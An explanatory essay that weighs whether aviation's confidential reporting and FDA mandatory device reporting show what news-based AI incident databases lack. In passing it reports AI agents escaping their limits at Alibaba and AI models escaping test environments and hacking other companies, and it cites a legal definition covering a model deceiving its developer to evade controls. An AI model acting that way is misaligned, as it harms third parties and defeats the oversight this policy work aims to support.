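# Whether aviation and medical-device incident reporting show what AI incident databases lack

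## What AI incident databases record, and what critics say is missing

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an artificial intelligence system played a part in harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, a false facial recognition match leading to an arrest, or a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user. Since 2018, volunteers, small independent groups and one intergovernmental body have built several, mostly from news stories. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency with no regulatory power, investigates accidents to find their causes. Medical-device makers must by law tell the US Food and Drug Administration when a device may have killed or seriously injured someone.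 Critics of the AI databases, including some of the people who run them, think AI needs something similar.

### From news story to entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as a project of Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. According to the database's own history, its early compilers ran Google searches, opened promising links from the first three pages of results and added the events they judged relevant.

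Today anyone can submit a link to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides what to do with it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source document, stored with its title, author, dates, web address and full text. An incident is the editors' own short account of an event, and it can have many reports attached. Editors add a report of a lawsuit over a crash, for example, to the existing entry for the crash. To open a new incident, the editor needs a specific event, a harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and a reason to think that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, picks a date, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer,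 the harmed parties and the systems involved. One editor told the AI Incident Database in 2023 that finding the date of first harm and the system's developer could be time-consuming.

Most of the material comes from news reports, though this isn't a requirement. Atherton and McGregor prefer a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure when one is publicly available. The editors record what sources allege and do not investigate, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

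The AIID held 547 incidents and 2,813 reports in September 2023, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). A year later, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported over 750 incidents. On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was Incident 1697, with report number 7977. A later listing of incidents involving *Large language model developers* includes Incident 1783. These are serial numbers, and editors retire some when they merge duplicates, so the true totals are probably a little lower.

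Much of that growth comes from Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database's lead editor. The leaderboard on the database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, roughly half of the total; the next entry, "Anonymous", has 156. Atherton's choices about what to look into therefore shape the record. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 incidents, at least fifteen of them about Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated election videos there prompted a search through older local press coverage, and warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

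The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) started in June 2019 and held more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. According to Dixon and Frase, contributors find stories or receive them from the public, and an editorial team takes each through six steps: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish. The team weighs relevance, impact, credibility and volume, and keeps the results in an online spreadsheet. It classifies harm to users, society and the environment separately from harm to the organisation behind the system, such as lost money or reputation.

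The AI incidents monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, is largely automated. The OECD offers it to policymakers as an evidence base. The software takes articles from Event Registry, a news-data service, and groups those that cover the same event. A language model then labels the event an incident or a hazard (a harm that could plausibly follow but hasn't yet) and generates a written explanation. Each entry also lists the date, the country, the industries affected and the relevant OECD principles. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, some ten times the AIID's total. Much of that gap must come from differences in what each project counts and how strictly it checks. In one case the OECD's software described its information as "unverified and anonymous" but still classed the event as an incident, because the account described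 people losing their jobs.

### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. AIID editors accept some near misses, which they call "near harm", but only where something outside the system prevented the injury. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count. Errors that stay inside testing or a private draft usually don't count either. This boundary is sensible for an archive of harms, but it leaves out events that engineers would want to count, because each time a safeguard trips, they get some idea of how often people depend on it.

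*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several other definitions. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act apply the terms "incident" and "serious incident" only to harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly but includes one case that does not require anyone to be hurt. In that case, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The AIAAIC definition also covers potential harm, but it requires that the event "becomes public", which excludes failures that a company keeps to itself.

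Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, whereas established high-risk industries collect them routinely. A news-based database can include only the near misses that journalists report.

### Who reports, who must, and who investigates

In their paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase divide reporting to outside bodies into three kinds. In mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. In voluntary reporting, an agency or professional group invites reports. Citizen reporting resembles voluntary reporting, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. Dixon and Frase class the AIID and AIAAIC as citizen reporting.

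The labels are useful, but they don't separate who makes the report from whether that person has to make it. Whether anyone then investigates is a third question. US road safety shows that these can combine in different ways. Since 2021 the road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, so the reporters are insiders with a legal duty. The same regulator runs a website where any driver can complain about a car, and those complaints can lead to an investigation and a recall. In aviation, the pilots and mechanics who write to ASRS are insiders with no duty to report. The NTSB relies on compulsory notice of accidents, but it also investigates them.

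So a call for "aviation-style reporting" for AI could mean protection for engineers who report problems, a legal duty on their employers to report, or a team of investigators with access to the logs. Each would place different burdens on different people, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

### What the critics propose

Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, propose a "hybrid" framework that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under one set of minimum federal requirements. It would also include a standard classification of harms, an independent investigation agency, and automatic recording in AI systems, similar to flight recorders. They call citizen reporting invaluable but insufficient, because the public may not catch every incident and databases with different categories are hard to compare.

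In 2025 Dixon and Frase followed this with *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, on what a report should contain. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the proposal would require companies to report all incidents, whatever their severity, and near misses. Each report would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, who suffered it, and the surrounding context. It would also include technical data, very little of which could come from a newspaper, such as the developer's own documentation of the model and its training data.

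*AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, argued that the UK's technology department lacked an up-to-date picture of AI failures and should learn of new harms "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting". It cited aviation and medicine as precedents. Its recommendations were fairly modest: the government should begin with failures in its own use of AI, ask regulators where the worst gaps are, and build capacity in the department, perhaps with a pilot database.

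Shaffer Shane opens by citing over 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, as recorded by news outlets. The figure is good evidence that AI systems fail often and that press monitoring finds many of the failures. It doesn't measure how many the press missed, and CLTR's case depends on that number.

On the AI Incident Database's page on defining incidents, the Responsible AI Collaborative attributes part of an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to the industry's habit of examining its own failures. It also acknowledges that aviation has clear definitions, while people still argue over what AI is. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the founders always expected companies and governments to contribute their own records. After eight years, this has not happened in the way they hoped, in large part because companies fear creating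 evidence for lawsuits. McGregor now advises governments to start with security incidents, where reporting channels already exist and the politics are easier, and to broaden later. This is much less than CSET asks for, but McGregor shares the aim, and the disagreement seems to be about what is politically achievable.

These sources are not wholly independent. Frase sits on the Collaborative's board, McGregor reviewed the CSET paper before publication, and the two co-authored the 2024 paper on lessons for editors. Their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the same view reached by two separate groups. In a 2022 academic study, Turri and Dzombak made a related comparison of AI incident databases with ASRS, the NTSB's accident records and a register of software vulnerabilities, paying particular attention to who writes the entries. Pilots, flight attendants and mechanics wrote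 the million or so reports in ASRS, while the NTSB rigorously investigates every accident in its records.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for copying the older systems runs like this:

1. Reporting systems in aviation and medicine receive information that the press does not.
2. That information made those fields safer.
3. News-based AI databases lack information of this kind.
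4. Similar institutions would obtain it for AI.

If all four premises hold, there is a strong reason to build such institutions, though someone would still have to show that they are worth their cost. But some of the premises could be true and others false. Pilots might tell NASA things that journalists never hear, yet flying might have become safer mainly for other reasons, such as better aircraft and training. Or the reports might have mattered a great deal in aviation, but AI companies' staff might have nothing comparable to report, or might not want to report it.

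The AIID's own editors largely accept that AI databases lack inside information. Atherton and McGregor write that harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented, while English-language stories about prominent companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented. The database also has limited coverage of causes. It hosts a classification of technical causes, whose labels coders mark as known or potential, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of the database's classifications to every incident. It also lacks a denominator, the amount of use needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

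Companies hold records of more incidents than the databases list. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, September 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and others had recorded tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most had caused no known harm in the real world, and many would presumably fail the AIID's tests for inclusion. Still, Atherton's roundup for May to July lists only eleven incidents under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Journalists obtained the total, which has some value, but engineers at other companies would need details of the incidents to know what to fix.

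### The case for collecting from the news

News-based databases have lasting value because they need no company's consent, which matters when companies have legal reasons to keep quiet. They are also public, so anyone can read the sources behind an AIID entry, dispute the summary or download the whole collection. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* draws on this collection, using a language model to rate each incident on thirteen kinds of harm, and warns that voluntary submission biases the sample. A confidential system gives up some of this openness to encourage more candid reports.

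News reports also include harms that no regulator covers and no insider would report. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup, 64 (43 per cent) concern scams and impersonation (27), political influence operations (25) or synthetic sexual imagery (12). The share is weak evidence of how common such harms are, but it shows what kind of event fills the database. In most of these cases the person who used the AI is the wrongdoer. A fraudster who clones a voice will not file a safety report, and the company that built the cloning tool may never learn of the call, but the victim, the police and the local paper know about it.

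Dixon and Frase accept a version of this point. They keep citizen reporting in their framework because a legal duty covers only what its drafters thought to include, and AI systems are used in too many settings for existing regulators to cover them all. News reports also miss incidents, because they depend on somebody outside the company noticing that AI was involved. A job applicant rejected by a scoring system often won't know it exists, and then only the people who run the system can report the problem.

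## Confidential reporting and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes clipping the corner of a Class B airspace in California. Pilots may enter this zone around a major airport only with a controller's clearance. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and Accascina understood "remain clear" as "you are cleared". Nobody was hurt, so newspapers had nothing to report. But the same garbled message could have ended worse on another day, and Accascina reported it to ASRS.

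### How ASRS handles a report

Anyone may file a report, though most people who do so work in aviation. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots wrote just over half. Other civilian pilots sent 1,418 and flight attendants sent 1,302, while controllers and mechanics each sent about 260.

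The reports go to NASA, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, helps to pay for the system. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency set up a reporting programme in 1975 and decided within months that people would share more information if another organisation received the reports. NASA has expertise in aviation but does not regulate airlines and cannot punish a pilot. Its ASRS analysts are active and retired pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

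The form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one of them may phone the reporter to clear up a point. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, then destroy the original. The confidential report is now close to anonymous, because NASA no longer holds the reporter's name. The FAA's 2021 guidance records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

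Filing also gave Accascina some protection from punishment. The FAA does not ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It can still hear of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. It may then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine and no licence suspension if four conditions hold:

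1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot lacks the competence to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

The returned strip serves as the proof required by the fourth condition. The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA asks people not to report these to ASRS. If someone does, NASA passes the report on with the person's name attached, sending accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA.

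If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a warning, without names, to whoever can fix it. Urgent problems get an "alert bulletin" and lesser ones a "For Your Information" notice, and staff discuss some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. ASRS cannot order repairs, but recipients sometimes agree to make changes. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA agreed to correct charts that disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern. By April 2026 NASA had sent over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Reports that do not lead to an alert may still be useful. Analysts choose some for a public database, and a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, prints excerpts for other pilots to learn from.

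### What the reports add, and whether they made flying safer

ASRS exists because one airline's near miss was not shared with others. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA, the NTSB then discovered that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The near miss is perhaps the best example of the first premise, that reporting systems can receive information the press does not.

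Near misses also greatly outnumber accidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting in nine American industries, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1 per cent did major harm. They also quote an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Insiders can often explain near misses, too. Radar could have shown that Accascina's plane was in the wrong place, but only the pilot could say what had come through the headset.

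The reports are far from complete. People who know about ASRS or trust it report more, so a hazard can look worse in one area simply because pilots there are more willing to file reports. NASA therefore treats a count of reports as a minimum, which is one reason the count can't be turned into an accident rate.

The second premise, that this information made flying safer, is harder to establish. NASA says that ASRS was "key" to developing crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions. It also says that ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight, and played a part in the origins of the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. These claims are plausible, but they come from the agency that runs ASRS, and other people and organisations also worked on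 each change. Aircraft, training and traffic control all improved over the same fifty years, and NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

The Los Angeles "X" is better evidence, but it supports a smaller claim, that somebody reported a hazard and an airport fixed it. There have probably been thousands of such repairs, and at least one very likely prevented an accident. But nobody can say how much of aviation's safety record is due to ASRS, and it can't be worked out from the 81-fold fall in deaths that the Responsible AI Collaborative cites.

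### Copying the model

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it is the right model for AI. Their main evidence is a similar system for railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which NASA also runs and which also keeps names confidential. In 2022, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some others had left because they thought it ineffective.

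This is a warning, but I think a narrower one than "the model failed". A pilot can file with ASRS whether or not the airline approves, while C3RS depends on the railway company signing up.

The figure also counts companies rather than workers, and railways differ greatly in size. For AI, C3RS is mainly a warning against a reporting channel that employers can decline to join.

Wei and Heim give other reasons for doubt. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. An airline reveals little by describing a confusing taxiway, but an AI company may have to reveal how it built a product to explain why the product failed. The AI industry also has almost no unions. This matters less for ASRS than for the Aviation Safety Action Program, a sister programme that the FAA runs with unions, though that programme also feeds reports into ASRS.

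AI also has no single group that could report failures as pilots do. A general-purpose model can fail in a bank, a school or a hospital, and the person who notices may have no connection with the developer. This problem looks more manageable, because the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of worker, and Wei and Heim suggest that AI could have several channels too.

The people responsible for an AI system may also not know what it did. In a comment below Accascina's article on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores describes how an AI agent called ROME escaped its limits at Alibaba. When a firewall detected the activity, the team first assumed it was an ordinary security breach. They traced it to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. A pilot who enters the wrong airspace usually finds out soon enough to report it. For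 AI agents, a reporting channel may be of little use unless companies also keep logs and read them.

Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by Dolbeer in response to some sceptics' argument that voluntary systems miss most events. The study estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. That figure concerns the FAA's records of wildlife strikes, not ASRS, and it doesn't cover near misses. It also depends on an estimate of the strikes that nobody reported. A bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft, several people may notice it, and reporting it is seldom embarrassing. At least ten other systems also supplemented the main one. The study is therefore evidence that voluntary reporting can be nearly complete for visible events that carry little blame, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an engineer would report a mistake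 that only two colleagues know about.

### Protecting people and protecting companies

ASRS protects individuals who might otherwise have their licences suspended. But many proposals for AI incident reporting would collect reports from companies, which mostly worry about lawsuits.

McGregor explains that incident records create a legal risk for companies. A person who sues for damages must establish a harm, and a court may order the company to hand over records that describe one. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand other cases awaited the outcome. McGregor thinks courts may come to treat AI systems as defective products in the same way. Companies collect bug reports and user complaints, but the risk of liability is a reason not to classify these as incidents or record their causes.

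McGregor advises companies to let their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This should make products safer, but on its own it would leave the lesson with the company's own staff, as happened at the first airline in 1974.

Immunity for companies might persuade them to share more, but ASRS is a poor precedent for it. The FAA's waiver covers only FAA penalties and does not apply to accidents, and an injured passenger can still sue. To remove the obstacle McGregor describes, immunity would have to cover lawsuits over actual harm, which is much more protection than ASRS gives pilots.

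Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept such an offer after a summer in which AI companies repeatedly disclosed containment failures. Flores also points out that controllers and military radar operators can see aircraft for themselves, whereas the public learned of the AI failures only when the companies chose to disclose them. Immunity is valuable to a pilot because the FAA may find out about an incident anyway, so a company that expects nobody to find out has less reason to report in exchange for it. Outsiders do sometimes notice, though. By Flores's own account, the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion by OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI disclosed it. Accascina replied that a common system of record would at least be better than none.

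Protecting the people who report would be closer to the aviation model. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that sets standards and, like NASA in aviation, does not enforce rules. Reporters could reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation. The legal protection matters because AI engineers have no FAA licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employers. Confidentiality alone may not protect a reporter when only a few people could have written the report.

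Outside researchers need protection as well. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that many of them do not report the flaws they find, partly because the law does not protect independent testing of AI systems. Congress could protect these researchers without excusing any company for harm it causes.

McGregor's advice that governments start with security incidents avoids some of the dispute over liability. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), to which McGregor contributed, helps explain why this is easier. In a conventional security incident, the company operating the system is the victim of an outside attack, whereas in a safety incident the AI system harms somebody else. A company has much less to lose by reporting that a criminal broke in than by reporting that its chatbot encouraged a suicide. Starting with security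 is therefore politically sensible, but it delays the reporting of many of the kinds of harm recorded in the AIID.

### Two voluntary proposals from 2026

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) follows this security-first approach, and its draft cites ASRS as a model. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, published the draft on 4 August 2026. The drafters included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish guidance on preventing them.

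Joining would be voluntary. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes draft rules that would require members to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. They would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to give an update on repairs. They would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, permissions and records of the tools the agent used.

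SAFE differs considerably from ASRS. The Linux Foundation's announcement says the NASA system responds to "flight accidents", which NASA asks people not to report to it. An Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software around an AI agent to a flight recorder, but ASRS relies mainly on what people write and say on the phone. Several of SAFE's reportable events are breaches that have already affected another organisation, so in aviation terms they are closer to accidents than to Accascina's error. SAFE may still be a good idea, since preserved logs would help with cases like the one at Alibaba, but the success of ASRS is weak evidence that companies would report such events.

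SAFE also lacks a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a disclosure against the company that made it. The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats will be enough, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But that habit developed among companies reporting attacks on themselves, and under SAFE a company may be reporting an intrusion by its own agent. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive covered the proposal.

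Accascina supports the idea but objects that SAFE has no public body in NASA's role. Participating organisations would run it, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina suggests that public-interest institutions help define incidents and distribute lessons, without handing SAFE to governments. Accascina also thinks that, by default, reports should be confidential and lessons public, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish. ASRS already works roughly like this, because any pilot can read *CALLBACK*, whoever employs them. This may be harder for AI, because NASA can publish the details of an error that thousands of pilots might have made, whereas a detailed account of a failure in a leading model could easily reveal which of a few developers built it.

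SAFE remained a proposal in September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation (Campus Technology, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, 2026). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as a request for comments that month.

Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026, and the House referred it to its science committee. Ross then offered a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). It would direct NIST, a public agency, to support voluntary reporting and to develop a national database of AI "flaws", which NIST, a university or a research institution could maintain. A flaw means conditions or behaviour that allow an AI system to violate a safety or security policy,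 whether or not anyone is harmed. The database could therefore include warnings that a collection of news stories misses.

For actual incidents, NIST would only bring together companies, researchers and others to consider a voluntary process and assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. The agency would have three years to report back to Congress. McGregor welcomes the bill's voluntary starting point and its attention to definitions, but expects that settling its terms, thresholds and how it works in practice will be politically difficult. The replacement text contains no guarantee of confidentiality and no protection from penalties or lawsuits. It would give AI a public agency to receive reports, as pilots have in NASA, but without the promises that persuade pilots to send them. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce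 it.

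## Mandatory reporting and the record of device and drug surveillance

A law can require reports from companies that would not volunteer them. The United States has required medical device makers to report incidents for decades. Hundreds of their devices now contain AI, so their reports are some of the best evidence of what mandatory AI incident reporting would produce.

### Who must tell the FDA, and when

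The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a manufacturer 30 days to report that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that the manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The duty therefore covers some near misses. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it has five working days to report. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions.

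The FDA requires drug companies, but not doctors or patients, to report adverse reactions. A company must tell the agency within 15 days when it learns of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. According to the National Academies, the agency can withdraw a drug's approval if the company does not report correctly. The FDA does not require doctors to report because the states regulate the practice of medicine. A company can report only what it learns, and much of that comes from doctors and patients who chose to contact it. AI companies are better placed in one respect, since they may hold logs of what their systems did, but those logs seldom record what happened to the user afterwards.

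The public has been able to search device reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA has launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), beginning with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. At launch, the FDA planned to move device reports to AEMS in May 2026, but the announcement came too early to confirm that it did. AEMS will combine seven databases that handled about 6 million reports a year, and the FDA will publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. These changes should make reports easier to find. But MAUDE's main problems come from the rules on who must report and what a report must contain, and the announcement doesn't change those rules.

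### CSET's evidence for mandates

In their CSET paper, Dixon and Frase use several comparisons to show that mandates bring in more reports and make people safer. The most striking comes from New York, where hospitals have had to report adverse events since 1985. The state's system recorded 11,028 of them between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a voluntary national system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from New York.

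The two systems counted different kinds of event. The Joint Commission wanted the gravest cases, such as a patient's suicide, surgery on the wrong patient, or a medication error that caused death or permanent loss of function (*Sentinel Events*, 1999). New York's definition covers any unintended and undesirable development in a patient's condition, including blood clots and wound infections after surgery. The New York State Department of Health's *New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System Report* gives about 30,000 reports a year for 2002 to 2004, so the 11,028 must be a subset. Flink and colleagues (2005), who made the comparison in *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, probably counted the serious events whose causes hospitals had to investigate. Those categories still appear broader than the Joint Commission's, since they include,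 for example, any unexpected cardiac arrest that needed advanced resuscitation, even if the patient recovered.

Some gap would very likely remain even if the definitions matched. But the Joint Commission's programme is a poor proxy for voluntary reporting in general, because the Commission can withdraw a hospital's accreditation, whereas NASA has no such power over the pilots who report to ASRS. According to Relias Media's *Numbers show most reports from media*, most of the programme's early reports did not come from hospitals. To that extent, the programme resembled a news-based database.

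Dixon and Frase also compare the 103 participants in a federal voluntary programme with the country's 6,129 hospitals. The two numbers count different things, because the participants are organisations that gather reports from hospitals, and each can serve many.

A mandate doesn't guarantee complete reporting either. New York's health department searched discharge records for complications that hospitals should have reported, and nurses checked the patients' charts. In the first five months of 2001, the hospitals in the study had reported 16 of 67 blood clots, 11 of 38 heart attacks and 5 of 43 wound infections, or 22 per cent overall. The department gave them the results and directed them to look for what they had missed. For the rest of the year, they reported 113 of 128 clots, 21 of 45 heart attacks and 38 of 46 infections, or 79 per cent overall. There were only about fifteen hospitals,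 and all of them knew the state was checking. Still, the legal duty was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come mostly from the checking.

The state also ordered every hospital to check the previous two years for unreported events, and waived penalties for those reported within a set period. *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) describes one hospital that reviewed 560 cases and found 187 reportable events. In 2004 New York City's hospitals still filed only 953 reports per 100,000 discharges, against 1,745 in the Finger Lakes region, and the health department thought under-reporting explained most of such differences. The New York City Comptroller (2009) found a similar gap in 2006 between the city and the area to its north.

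Dixon and Frase's road-safety comparison has a similar weakness, because it compares investigations with reports. Between 2016 and 2021, the regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After it ordered companies to report crashes in 2021, it recorded 522. Investigating a crash takes far more work than receiving a report, so the 42 were never a count of every crash the regulator knew about. More cars also had the technology by then. Dixon and Frase say the 522 crashes cover the period up to May 2023, but the summaries they cite came out in June 2022, which suggests that the reports arrived in under a year. Because of the order, the regulator almost certainly learned of crashes it would otherwise have missed, but these figures don't show how many. They also don't show whether the cars were becoming safer, because that would require the number of miles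 driven.

They give one example of a mandate reducing harm. New York analysed its reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body and issued new protocols in 2001. Cases then fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Chance could easily explain a drop of that size. If the risk had not changed, each of the 42 cases would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 28 per cent of the time.

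Figures over longer periods don't show a clear fall. The New York State Department of Health lists 16, 27, 23, 35 and 18 cases for the years 1998 to 2002. *The New York Model*, by Faltz, Morley and colleagues, gives 9, 21 and 22 for 2003 to 2005. These counts differ from CSET's, perhaps because the state reclassified some cases. The paper, three of whose four authors worked for the health department, concludes that the data had "not yet demonstrated a reduction". Its authors couldn't tell whether better reporting was hiding an improvement.

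The reports were also useful because hospitals had to analyse the causes of each serious event. An expert panel studied 254 of these analyses before rewriting the state's protocol, and the new version became compulsory in March 2007. Earlier analyses had shown that surgeons sometimes fitted a left knee component in a right knee because the words "left" and "right" on the packaging were exceptionally small. A journalist is unlikely to have discovered that, and a hospital could act on it without knowing how often the mistake happens.

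### The FDA's reports on AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. Malfunctions accounted for 857 of the reports, injuries for 84 and deaths for 2. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98 per cent of the reports, compared with about 85 per cent for devices without AI. Its table doesn't support the 98 per cent figure, because the four largest product categories hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82 per cent. The reports are concentrated, but it is unclear whether they are more concentrated than those for other devices.

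The products with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous. Their makers may be unusually conscientious about reporting, or more people may use them, and MAUDE does not record how many of each device are in use. Some reports on the glucose monitor describe the user's own mistake, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

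Many reports also lack basic information:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The paper's counts for the second row give 65 per cent, not 73, which is still well above 43. AI may not be the reason for the difference. Over a quarter of the reports concern the glucose monitor, which people use at home, and its maker sometimes noted that a customer had stopped answering questions. The gaps still matter for AI, because a program can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

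Both deaths were of users of the same monitor. A spouse reported one death, which later proved unrelated to the device. In the other case, the husband said that the user had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the device was involved. Neither should count as a death caused by AI. An injury report about software that assesses blood flow to the heart has a similar problem. A patient received a false all-clear, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues suggest an independent investigation of serious cases before anyone files the report. This would make the record more accurate, but it would delay warnings, and regulators often want to hear of a suspected danger before anyone has confirmed the cause.

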